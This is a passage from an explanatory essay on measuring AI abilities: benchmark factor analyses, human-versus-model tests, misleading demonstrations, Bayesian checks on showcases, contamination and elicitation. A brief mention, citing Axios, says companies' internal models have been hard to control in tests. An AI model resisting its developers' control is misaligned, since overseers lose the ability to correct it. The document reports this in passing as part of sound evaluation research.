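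The improvement may also come from better weighting of the benchmarks. A plain average counts every benchmark equally, even if some are noisier than others. With three factors, the method can give more weight to the informative ones, which could improve predictions even in a deep world. Also, when Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors, so the test can't show whether academic scores alone would have been enough.

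Zhu draws a practical distinction that holds despite these doubts. A single index is good at separating models released far apart in time, because so much of it tracks release date. It is less useful for choosing between two models released in the same month, when there is more reason to look at individual benchmarks.

### Has the general factor weakened?

If developers have begun to specialise, the general factor should be shrinking. Krakauer, at the Santa Fe Institute, looked for this in 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, though only some had enough scores for each comparison. The table shows the share of variance that the first component captured in three periods. The first comparison uses four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and the second adds GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

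| Models released | Four benchmarks | Five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
| Later, to 2025 | 64% (4 models) | Too few models |

According to Krakauer, the figure rose to 92% because developers were all taking the same approach, training larger models on more data. It fell as they moved towards reasoning models, tools and specialised training for code. This fits the contingent world, or one that was becoming more contingent.

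The samples are too small to support much of this. Krakauer's checks confirmed a first factor in every group large enough to test, but never confirmed a second. The group of four models and four benchmarks was too small to check, so its 64% describes only those four models.

Krakauer argues that the earlier fall, from 92% to 77%, must be real, because models released within a few months of one another have little time to improve together. But the first period lasted thirteen months and the second six, so models in the first had more time to improve on everything, which would raise the correlations. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach full marks on a benchmark, their scores differ less and chance matters more, so correlations can fall even if no model has specialised.

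Across all 19 models with five scores, the first component captured 90% of the variance. Removing the trend over time reduced this to 77%, and every pair of benchmarks was still positively correlated. Zhu's adjustment, on newer models and different benchmarks, also left a large general factor, so the trend over time probably doesn't fully explain it.

Krakauer also removed the general factor and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative. Krakauer reads this as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another, but most of the pattern is a result of arithmetic. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the general factor, each model's leftover scores must add up to roughly zero, so a high score has to be balanced by low ones. The average correlation between them would then be about −1 ÷ 4 = −0.25 even if no skill harmed another, which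 is close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

Scores on competition mathematics remained closely related to scores on graduate-level science, as did scores on school arithmetic and programming. The same two pairs had the strongest correlations when Krakauer removed only the time trend. These pairings suggest that hard reasoning and carrying out routine steps are partly separate abilities, though 19 models is a small sample.

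### When people take the tests too

All of these analyses describe how models differ from one another, so a factor analysis of models can't reveal a weakness that every model shares equally. Models can therefore show a strong general factor and still share glaring weaknesses.

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) used factor analysis on the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a general factor, but leading models still failed tasks that people find simple. In one task, the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes already ruled out. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when given only pictures of the boxes and 0.99 when also given a text description. People did well either way, and their main difficulty was remembering earlier moves. The models made mistakes even though they had a full record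 of those moves.

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 downloadable models text versions of 13 psychological tasks. When asked to repeat nine digits, the models got 75% right and people got 33%. When asked to repeat three digits backwards, the models got 61% right and people got 96%. The digits stayed visible to the models, so this wasn't a fair test of memory, but that makes the failures on three digits more surprising. The models' scores shared two dimensions, one closely related to model size. Larger models scored higher on that dimension but were not consistently more like people. Grouping the tasks by the human ability they were designed to test, such as working memory, predicted scores no better than grouping them at random. Names taken from human psychology may therefore be a poor guide to which of a model's abilities belong together.

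In September 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, extended Epoch's index to include people. One scale could not hold both. Most people find the ARC-AGI puzzles easy and can only guess at GPQA's science questions, while many models show the reverse, so neither test can be the harder one for everybody. The lab therefore gave each test-taker four abilities, a₁ to a₄, and each benchmark four weights, w₁ to w₄, for how much it depends on each. If g is the score from pure guessing, d the difficulty and S the same S-shaped curve that Epoch uses, then:

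expected score = g + (1 − g) × S(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ − d)

Because the abilities are added together, a strong one can make up for a weak one. In the invoice assistant described earlier, however, one weak step ruined the whole job. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

The human test-takers were groups, ranging from average people to skilled generalists, experts in a field, top performers and committees of experts. The lab named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most.

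| Ability | Benchmarks that define it | Best models in late August 2026 | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | Advanced science questions, FrontierMath | Above every human group | Already passed |
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI puzzles, simple physics in pictures | Probably above average people, below experts | Experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Agentic Capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | About level with skilled generalists | Committees of experts by mid-2027 |
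| Legacy QA | Older question-answering tests | Unknown | None |

On GPQA's hardest set, experts scored 81% in their own subjects and the best model scored 95%. Skilled people from other subjects scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Every model rated on this scale since 2023 scored above the human groups, including models that nobody would call better scientists than a professor. The lab concludes that scores on these tests depend more on broad recall than on the ability to do science. People lead on Legacy QA only because nobody has run its main benchmarks on recent models.

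A statistical model with four abilities predicted scores much better than a version with one. The lab tested this by repeatedly leaving out a score and checking how probable each version made it. The four-ability version's log-likelihood was about 1,000 units higher, with a standard error of 33. Each unit makes the observed scores about 2.7 times as probable. Only about fifty of the scores came from people, so most of the gain probably reflects differences among AI models. The result is good evidence that a single number doesn't fully describe ability, but it doesn't show that there are exactly four abilities or that developers have to improve them separately.

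The details are less certain because the data are thin. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the average test-taker had about six. Many different sets of abilities therefore fit the data equally well, and repeated runs of the calculation produced different ones. To get a consistent set, the lab had to add two assumptions. The first was that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and committees at least as good as their members. The second was that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. The second assumption is sensible, but it assumes some general improvement, and the analysis is partly meant to measure how general the improvement is.

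Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, with models about to overtake every group on agentic tasks but still below average people in fluid intelligence. Both placements fit the scores equally well. The projected dates in the table come from the other six runs and assume that progress continues at the rate of the previous 18 months.

The human scores also vary in quality. On one set of hard mathematics problems, the "skilled generalist" was a single computer science student who didn't especially like mathematics, and the "expert" had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The average person's score for physics in pictures came from three volunteers. The lab had only a handful of human measurements for agentic tasks, and its dates for those tasks are among the nearest.

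Within weeks of the fluid intelligence projection, GPT-6 Astra achieved a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, although it needed OpenAI's own software to do so. If puzzles like these define fluid intelligence, the lab's projected date for expert-level performance may be too late. But the same model still makes simple mistakes about pictures, so a rapid rise in fluid intelligence scores could mean that models have become good at the puzzles without gaining all the abilities that the term suggests.

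## Why do impressive demonstrations mislead people?

People judge one another from small samples, and this usually works. Someone who talks fluently about tax law can almost certainly read a bus timetable, remember yesterday's meeting and notice when a client is upset, so an employer doesn't need to test for these abilities. Judging machines this way fails because a program can be fluent without the other abilities that nearly always accompany fluency in a person. People who do so overestimate a system after seeing its strengths and underestimate it after seeing a silly mistake.

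### From ELIZA to AlphaGo

The best-known early case is ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords in what users typed and turning their own words into questions. Some users confided in it anyway. When the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby proposed using computers as therapists, Weizenbaum objected that this would be immoral, whether or not it was feasible. *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which recounts the dispute, describes a common tendency to credit a machine with many other mental faculties after seeing it handle logic or language.

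Chess misled people in the same way. Newman recalls in *The AI Progress Paradox* that in the early days of computing, people assumed a machine would have to master "thinking" before it could play, because the only chess players they knew were people. Programmers then built decent chess programs that searched through possible moves and could do nothing else.

A related mistake is to treat an early success as a sign that the rest will follow. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this the first-step fallacy, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, took up the phrase in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). Dreyfus wrote that climbing a hill is no assurance that a climber who keeps going will reach the sky. The warning is sound, but it doesn't help predict where progress will stop. Dreyfus himself wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess,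 and he lost to one two years later.

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that people mistake performance, how well a system does a task, for competence, the wider ability they infer from it. If a stranger says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume the stranger also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether people can eat one. An image-labelling program of that time could produce the same caption but couldn't answer either question. Today's chatbots can answer both, although leading models still misread many everyday scenes.

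Companies have encouraged people to see demonstrations as signs of broader ability. IBM promoted Watson, its quiz-playing system, in a 2011 video before the system won the television show *Jeopardy!* The video, quoted in Andrew Ng's letter *AGI Progress Report*, promised something that could be "applied to all sorts of applications in the world". On its web page about AlphaGo, DeepMind cited the program's creative moments as a reason for confidence that AI could multiply human ingenuity. Ng thinks these successes led some people to overestimate the technology behind them. Newman compares this mistake to watching a tennis player win all four major tournaments and asking whether the same player will soon outpace cyclists in the Tour de France.

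### What people infer from one answer

People tend to infer an AI's other abilities from the ones they have seen. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, and that they still expect this after seeing evidence against it.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) has the largest collection of such judgements, with 18,972 examples based on questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions people changed nothing, so Vafa and colleagues concentrated on pairs where a change was likely. A program trained on the judgements predicted a 46% chance of a revision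 after a wrong answer, compared with 32% after a right one.

A more capable model can do worse in use because people infer too much from its successes. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who tries A soon learns to give it only arithmetic and gets no errors. A user who sees B solve a hard calculus problem may assume it can also do easier ones, and give it all three kinds of question. If there are equal numbers of each, a third of B's answers will be wrong.

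Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect by measuring how closely eight real models matched people's expectations, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For users willing to rely on a model with a 50% chance of being right, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. For users who require 99%, it scored lowest, at 0.379, and a much weaker model called Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392, though the difference is tiny. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on questions that a model got wrong, and both scores imply that people would have given the model about a 60% chance of answering them correctly, so the overconfidence is large for weak and strong models alike.

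Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, attribute such errors to projection, in which people assume that what is hard for a person is hard for a machine. They gave 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test to people and to ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and the people 67%, and the problems that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT. Yet 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's answers expected it to do worse on those problems. This pattern was about half as strong as when others predicted the answers of a randomly chosen person, so participants did not treat ChatGPT entirely like a person.

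In a further experiment, participants had 60 chances to assign a task to a person or to an AI, and saw whether their choice succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy tasks and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard tasks. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15% when it appeared as a plain "black box". The difference suggests that a humanlike manner encourages people to expect humanlike abilities, though with fewer than 60 people in each group, its true size could be much smaller or larger.

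### Explaining a concept without being able to use it

Exams rely on a similar inference. If a pupil can define a haiku, a teacher assumes the pupil can recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and good questions rule those ways out. The paper calls a set of such questions a keystone. If a machine misunderstands a concept in ways no person would, it can answer every keystone question correctly and still lack the concept. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

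GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then correctly answered that they didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they misjudged whether examples fitted it about 28% of the time and failed about 40% of the tasks that involved writing or editing an example.

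Mancoridis and colleagues report an error rate of 0.55 for judging examples, after doubling the raw rate so that pure guessing would score 1. A LessWrong critique, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that this makes the numbers look bigger, but it then halves all three rates when only the first had been doubled. Its better objection is that nobody gave people the same test. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues show individual mistakes that a person who understood the concept would be unlikely to make, but without human scores we don't know how much models and people differ.

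The seven models are now outdated, but newer work suggests that the gap between knowing and applying persists. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) studied stories in which a character lacks some piece of information. In an invented example, a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk without knowing it has gone sour. The small model Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified what such characters knew 99.4% of the time, but correctly predicted what they would do only 28.9% of the time. Random guessing between the two options in each question would have scored 50%, so the model must have leaned towards the wrong answer.

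Reminding the model of what the character knew raised its score from 28.9% to 63.2%, and a little extra training on related questions raised it to 69.7%. Part of the missing performance was therefore a capability overhang. But the reminder itself accounted for some of the improvement, and Saxena and colleagues caution that such recovery doesn't prove that all the necessary knowledge was already in the model. They tested only three small models, none close to the frontier.

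Stronger models can also fail because their broad knowledge hides a mistake. A model that knows the right definition may fill in a missing part without reporting that it was missing. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models would notice when a definition lacked a crucial part. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 accepted one such definition while supplying the missing condition in its written reasoning. In 78 cases, both of the reasoning models tested accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model rejected, though this doesn't show that the simpler models were better overall.

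### The consultants who trusted GPT-4

Skilled professionals can misjudge AI on work they know well. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes the 2023 experiment that popularised the phrase "jagged frontier", in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave realistic business tasks to 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. They randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

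About half of the consultants did 18 small tasks that suited GPT-4, in which they invented a new shoe and planned its launch. Those who used GPT-4 finished 12.2% more of the tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those who worked without it. Graders gave their answers an average of about 5.8 on a scale of 1 to 10, compared with 4.4 for the others.

The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in interview notes changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to miss this.

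| | Alone | With GPT-4 | With GPT-4 and prompting advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Coherence, as rated by graders (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

Graders who didn't know which brand was correct rated the coherence of each recommendation. Even among the wrong recommendations, those written with GPT-4 scored higher than those written without it. A client reading the reports would have found the worse advice more convincing. The prompting advice may have made consultants trust GPT-4 too much, but the difference in correctness between the GPT-4 groups with and without this advice could be due to chance.

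This result comes from a single task, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 would fail at it. In One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs*, one of them recalls that such a task was hard to find and that they settled on one that exploited the AI's blind spots. The result shows that experts can miss this kind of failure, but not how often they encounter it.

GPT-4 is long out of date, but spreadsheets are still difficult for AI. On *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of professional spreadsheet work, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest of 20 model configurations, passing 38.3% of attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 28 points lower. The benchmark tests models without human partners, so it doesn't show whether today's consultants would catch the errors.

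Recent experiments suggest that people often fail to notice when AI isn't helping them. Participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) expected short tasks to take 43.3 seconds with AI, but the tasks took 86.2. They predicted their times for working alone fairly accurately. On the easiest tasks, using AI took ten seconds longer than working alone. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research from the same year in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate and twice as confident.

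Asking a model to explain itself does not reliably correct a misleading impression. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes participants who had correctly predicted a model's next answer, then read its explanation of an earlier answer and focused on a plausible detail that was irrelevant to the next one.

### When users can't see where the errors are

The consultants' main problem was that they couldn't tell which task GPT-4 would get wrong. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) turns this problem into an economic model, starting with the analogy of a bridge. Each point along the bridge is a task, and the pylons are tasks the AI has mastered. Between pylons, the AI has to guess from what it knows on either side, so the planks sag, especially on longer spans.

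Suppose half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres. But the long spans take up 80% of the bridge, so the average span under a walker's feet is longer:

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Someone who can tolerate an average of 6 metres, and can't see the pylons, should stay off the bridge even though the engineer's average of 5 sounds safe. If the developer doubles the number of pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres and the walker's average halves to 3.4, so the bridge becomes worth crossing. The bridge is still proportionally as uneven as before, because the longer spans still cover 80% of it. In the same way, a model can improve everywhere and still surprise people.

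If people knew which tasks an AI could already do, they could use it for those tasks at once and avoid the rest, without waiting for further advances. In that case, the AI's ability on those tasks was an overhang that went unused because people had poor information about what it could do.

In the full version, pylons stand at random places, with an average of λ of them per unit of distance. The average gap is 1/λ, but the average gap around a random task is twice that, 2/λ. For a task at distance d from one end of a gap of length X, the expected squared error is d × (X − d) ÷ X. That is zero at a pylon and largest halfway between two, and it averages X ÷ 6 across the gap. Let q be the squared error at which the AI stops being worth using. A user who can't see the gaps should use the AI only if:

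q ≥ (2/λ) ÷ 6 = 1 ÷ (3λ)

An evaluator who mistakenly used the average gap would set the threshold half as high and recommend the AI to people who should refuse it.

The paradox applies only to an evaluator who averages over gaps. Most benchmarks average over questions, and if those questions resembled users' tasks, the average would already weight long gaps correctly. Often they don't, but that problem is separate from the paradox. Gans's point about hidden errors holds either way. The model also implies that when an AI's abilities vary sharply across many kinds of task, people are slow to learn where it is reliable. This fits the participants who still chose the AI for everything after 60 rounds. Gans did not test the model on data from real users.

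### What publicity leaves out

Most people don't see a random sample of what AI does. They see what somebody thought worth publishing. Suppose researchers try an AI system on 40 hard projects, and each has a 5% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.87, or 87%.

Suppose researchers try an AI system on 40 projects, and it has a 5% chance of succeeding at each. On average it will succeed at two and fail at 38, and few people would announce the failures. A better system with a 20% chance on each project is almost certain to succeed at least once, but the weaker system also has an 87% chance of doing so. News of a success is therefore only about 1.15 times as likely with the better system, so it barely helps a reader tell which system the researchers used. If the researchers had named one project in advance, success at that project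 would be four times as likely with the better system. This is why evaluators ask how many attempts were made to get a result.

The success is still real, and a system that solves one in twenty previously unsolved projects is useful, especially if failed attempts waste little time or money and someone can recognise the successes. Readers are misled when they assume the headline result is typical.

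Failures get publicity too. If a chatbot gives an absurd answer to one in 10,000 everyday questions, and people ask it 40,000 of them, the chance of at least one absurd answer is about 98%. A screenshot of that answer may reach far more people than the roughly 40,000 sensible ones.

Dreyfuss and Raux measured the effect of such answers using Dewey, a chatbot that gives advice to parents. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. Some saw a reasonable mistake, such as answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install one. Others saw a bizarre mistake, such as answering the same question by recommending baby food. A separate group of parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally unhelpful, but 49% of participants chose to receive a link to the chatbot after seeing a reasonable mistake,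 compared with 39% after a bizarre one. Most of Dewey's answers were highly useful, so the parents who turned away because of how its errors looked gave up a good tool. Later use of the chatbot differed in the same direction (3.3% against 1.3%), but that is only about 15 people against 6.

A 2026 experiment found less of this reaction. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for a chance to use it on new diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 21 after five, but they hardly depended on which diagrams the tool had got wrong. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams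 and 25 after failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people accept an unhumanlike tool if they can see where it fails, as they do with a calculator. Their participants saw all ten results roughly in order of difficulty, which makes a pattern much easier to notice than a single odd answer would. Even then, participants may have reacted too little. At the success rates they had seen, a turn was worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 after five, a drop of 20 cents, while the bids dropped by 6. (Participants had to write their own prompts, so some doubt about the better tool was reasonable.)

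*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* cites a 2015 finding that people became more averse to a forecasting program after seeing it perform, even when they saw it beat a human forecaster.

### Progress that few people see

If a chatbot already writes good letters, someone who only needs letters will see little difference in a new version that also solves research problems. In December 2024, the Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, described AI progress as increasingly illegible because everyday performance had improved only slightly in the previous year, while scores on difficult mathematics, science and programming had risen enormously. Most people outside those fields had no way to notice.

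OpenAI had announced its o3 model, which solved 25% of the problems on FrontierMath, up from a previous best of about 2%. The newsletter predicted that examples of o3 failing at common sense would circulate widely, and that people would use them to dismiss the real gains. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, pointed out that o3's abilities were oddly uneven, since far more people could beat its 72% on a benchmark of software repairs than could match its 25% in mathematics.

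Experts also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at FrontierMath. The mathematician Terence Tao had said of its hardest problems, "I think they will resist AIs for several years at least". o3's score of 25% was consistent with this, since it may have solved the easier problems. But less than two years after FrontierMath appeared, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of the hardest tier. Shlegeris had expected even a score like o3's to take more than a year.

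Some sceptical views from the early chatbot years have held up better than others. Ng wrote that AI had made one year of exciting progress in what might be a "50- or 100-year journey" towards AGI, and Newman estimated at about the same time that it would take decades. Neither period has ended yet. However, Ng also called language models "famous for shallow reasoning", and Newman thought GPT-4 had passed a school biology exam with shallow reasoning and a huge store of knowledge. That description is hard to apply to models that solve research-level mathematics. Newman did recognise the risk of underestimating AI, remarking that people kept declaring some feat a long way off and then watching AI achieve it "like three days later".

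The public may also be judging progress by the wrong models. Axios reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies have internal models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that these have been hard to control in tests. Outsiders can't measure that gap, and employees' fears don't establish what the models can and can't do. Kimi K3.1 Pro, described earlier, is a small case where the gap was measured. Moonshot withheld a version that was better at hacking than the one it released, so someone testing only the public version would have measured it correctly but underestimated what the company could build.

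## How can an evaluator tell a general advance from a narrow one?

When an AI system does something new, it may also have improved at many tasks unlike that one, which would make the advance general. If it has improved little beyond that task and close relatives, the advance is narrow. Real advances often fall in between, but the reasoning is easier to follow with just these two cases. An evaluator estimates how likely the published result would have been if the advance were general, and how likely if it were narrow. The more the two estimates differ, the more informative the result is.

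### How far one success should change a belief

Suppose an evaluator starts with a 30% belief that a new model is a general advance. The developer then announces an impressive success on a task of its own choosing. A general advance would very probably produce a showcase like this, say with a probability of 0.9. A narrow advance would often produce one too, say with a probability of 0.6, because the developer can pick whatever the model does best. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the new chance that the advance is general:

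(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.39, or 39%.

Now suppose the evaluator ignores the showcase, picks some tasks unlike anything the developer is known to have worked on, and writes down a pass mark before testing. A general advance might pass with a probability of 0.7, since even a broadly better model can fail an unfamiliar task, and a narrow one with a probability of 0.1. A pass would then raise the probability that the advance is general from 30% to 75%.

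| Evidence | Probability if general | Probability if narrow | Chance that the advance is general |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 30% |
| Showcase success | 0.9 | 0.6 | 39% |
| Pass on unfamiliar tasks fixed in advance | 0.7 | 0.1 | 75% |
| Failure on those tasks | 0.3 | 0.9 | 12.5% |

Only the ratio between the two probabilities matters, not how surprising the result is. If the showcase had been ten times less likely in both cases, at 0.09 and 0.06, the answer would still be 39%. So even when an amazing result is strong evidence that AI has advanced, it can be weak evidence of how broad the advance is.

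The showcase and the unfamiliar tasks together would raise the chance to 82%, provided that they are independent pieces of evidence. A second mathematics competition would add very little to the first, because a model that does well at one will probably do well at the other even if it has improved only at mathematics.

These numbers are invented, and evaluators will disagree about the right ones for a real case. The calculation is still useful because it focuses the argument on how easily a narrow system could have produced the same success. If the developer had trained the model specially for the showcase, the 0.6 might rise to 0.9, and the success would leave the chance of a general advance at 30%.

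### Checks on a success

The number of attempts matters for a single task as well as for a series of projects. In eight tries at a problem, a model with a 20% success rate will probably succeed at least once, and a model with a 90% success rate will probably fail at least once.

| Success rate per try | At least one success in eight tries | Success on all eight tries |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 − 0.8⁸ = 83% | 0.2⁸ = 0.0003% |
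| 90% | Almost 100% | 0.9⁸ = 43% |

A report that a model "can solve" the problem could describe either model. A model would need to succeed on about 92% of tries to have an even chance of getting all eight right. These figures assume that one try doesn't affect the next. Real errors tend to cluster on particular questions, as they did in Humanity's First Exam, so evaluators should measure both kinds of success instead of calculating one from the other.

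A system's ability to succeed at least once in several attempts matters more when someone can easily recognise a good attempt. If a program can check a proof, for example, a mathematician can discard seven failed attempts and keep the eighth. Succeeding every time matters more for a task like paying suppliers, because an office can't simply discard seven payments it has sent to the wrong one.

Human guidance is harder to count. People may choose the problem, suggest an approach, discard bad attempts or put most of their expertise into the instructions. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a campaign in which Claude models designed proteins for 15 targets, with minimal human involvement beyond the initial prompt. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that the prompt was roughly 16,000 words long. Both descriptions can be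 true, but a prompt of that length could contain a great deal of expert judgement.

The protein campaign also depended on special tools. Claude had established protein-design programs, such as RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN, and up to 12,500 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. Success with such tools is good evidence that a model can run a design project, but weaker evidence that it could do similar work in a field without them. An evaluator can check how much the set-up mattered by giving an older model the same prompt, programs and computing time. If the older model does nearly as well, the set-up explains most of the success.

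The campaign is a good example of reporting in one respect. Two Claude models had overall hit rates above 20%, and Anthropic also published how much the rates varied between targets, from 0% to 90%. Someone who saw only the 90% result would have greatly overestimated how well the models did overall.

To judge the effect of special training, an evaluator similarly needs to compare versions of a model with and without it. Moonshot provided a rare example on a large model when it removed security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro. Outsiders usually can't run such a test, so they have to ask the developer what the model was trained on.

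*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes a more specific problem, contamination, in which a model sees a benchmark's data during training and later scores well from memory. ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, may be an example. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. People publish descriptions of old software flaws and fixes for them, so the model may have read the answers during training.

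However, the rebuilt version may also be harder. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator could give both versions to security experts who had seen neither. If the experts scored 60% on the original and 55% on the rebuilt version, difficulty would explain about 5 points of Astra's 61-point drop, and familiarity with the old flaws would explain the other 56. Astra's score of 39% on unfamiliar flaws could still reflect a dangerous level of ability.

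Evaluators can also change a test without making it harder. Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically altered models' scores. A large drop after such a change suggests that the model had learned the wording. A steady score makes simple memorisation unlikely, but it doesn't show that the advance is general. A model could solve every rewording of a school algebra problem and still be unable to plan a journey.

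An evaluator can tell a general advance from a narrow one only by testing the model on tasks unrelated to the showcase. These tasks should differ from it in subject, in format and in how easily a program can check the answers, since the model's improvement may depend on any of these. The evaluator also has to report the results on every task. If a narrow advance has an independent 10% chance of improving performance on each of ten unrelated tasks, it has about a 65% chance of improving at least one, and a developer could announce only that one.

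### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

A model can pass an uncontaminated test that doesn't measure the ability it is named for. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers intended. A reading test has low construct validity if people can answer most of the questions without reading the passage.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences to see how well researchers establish construct validity. They warn that when a task is only weakly linked to the ability it is meant to measure, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. Such scores can lead to poorly supported scientific claims, misdirected research and policies without a sound basis. They also published a checklist for benchmark designers.

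Psychologists test such links by checking whether tests of the same ability agree closely (convergent validity) and tests of different abilities agree less (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both ideas to examine 56 benchmarks. AI benchmarks may not fully meet the second requirement, because in Epoch AI's data, described earlier, benchmarks in different categories agreed almost as closely as those in the same category. A "coding" score may therefore measure something that isn't specific to coding.

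Kearns argues that combining many flawed benchmarks should give a better estimate of an ability than any one of them, because their errors partly cancel. This works only for errors that differ from one benchmark to the next. Suppose ten mathematics benchmarks each have an independent random error of about 6 points, and special training has also raised the model's score on each one 5 points above the level that reflects its wider ability. Averaging reduces the random error to about 2 points, but the 5-point inflation remains.

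Developers have reason to train towards popular benchmarks, since customers and investors compare the scores. The training may teach real skills, but it can make the score a worse guide to how a model would do on other tasks. Similarly, a student who practises past physics papers learns some physics, but the exam mark becomes a worse guide to how the student would do in a laboratory. Companies can also influence a comparison without extra training. Kearns cites a 2025 finding that selective reporting of commercial models' results had distorted the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard.

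Less popular tests are valuable even if they are rough. A private set of 50 tasks from an accountant's own work has a large margin of error, but a developer is unlikely to have trained a model for it.

### Elicitation, the matching check on failures

A failure deserves as much scrutiny as a success, because the model may lack the ability or the evaluator may have prompted it poorly, allowed too few attempts or withheld a tool that ordinary users have. Evaluators use prompting, tools and further training to find out the best a model can do, a process called elicitation.

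A failed test is strong evidence that a model lacks an ability only when someone has tried hard to make the model succeed. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have an ability or to lack it, and that a model without it always fails. If a capable model would fail a plainly worded test half the time, one failure lowers the chance that the model has the ability from 50% to 33%. If the evaluator has tried good prompts, suitable tools and several attempts, a capable model might fail only 5% of the time, and a failure then lowers the chance from 50% to about 5%.

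GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate how much the software around a model can affect its results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with software that also preserves the model's own reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The higher score cost less, $19,000 instead of $26,000, so extra spending can't explain it.

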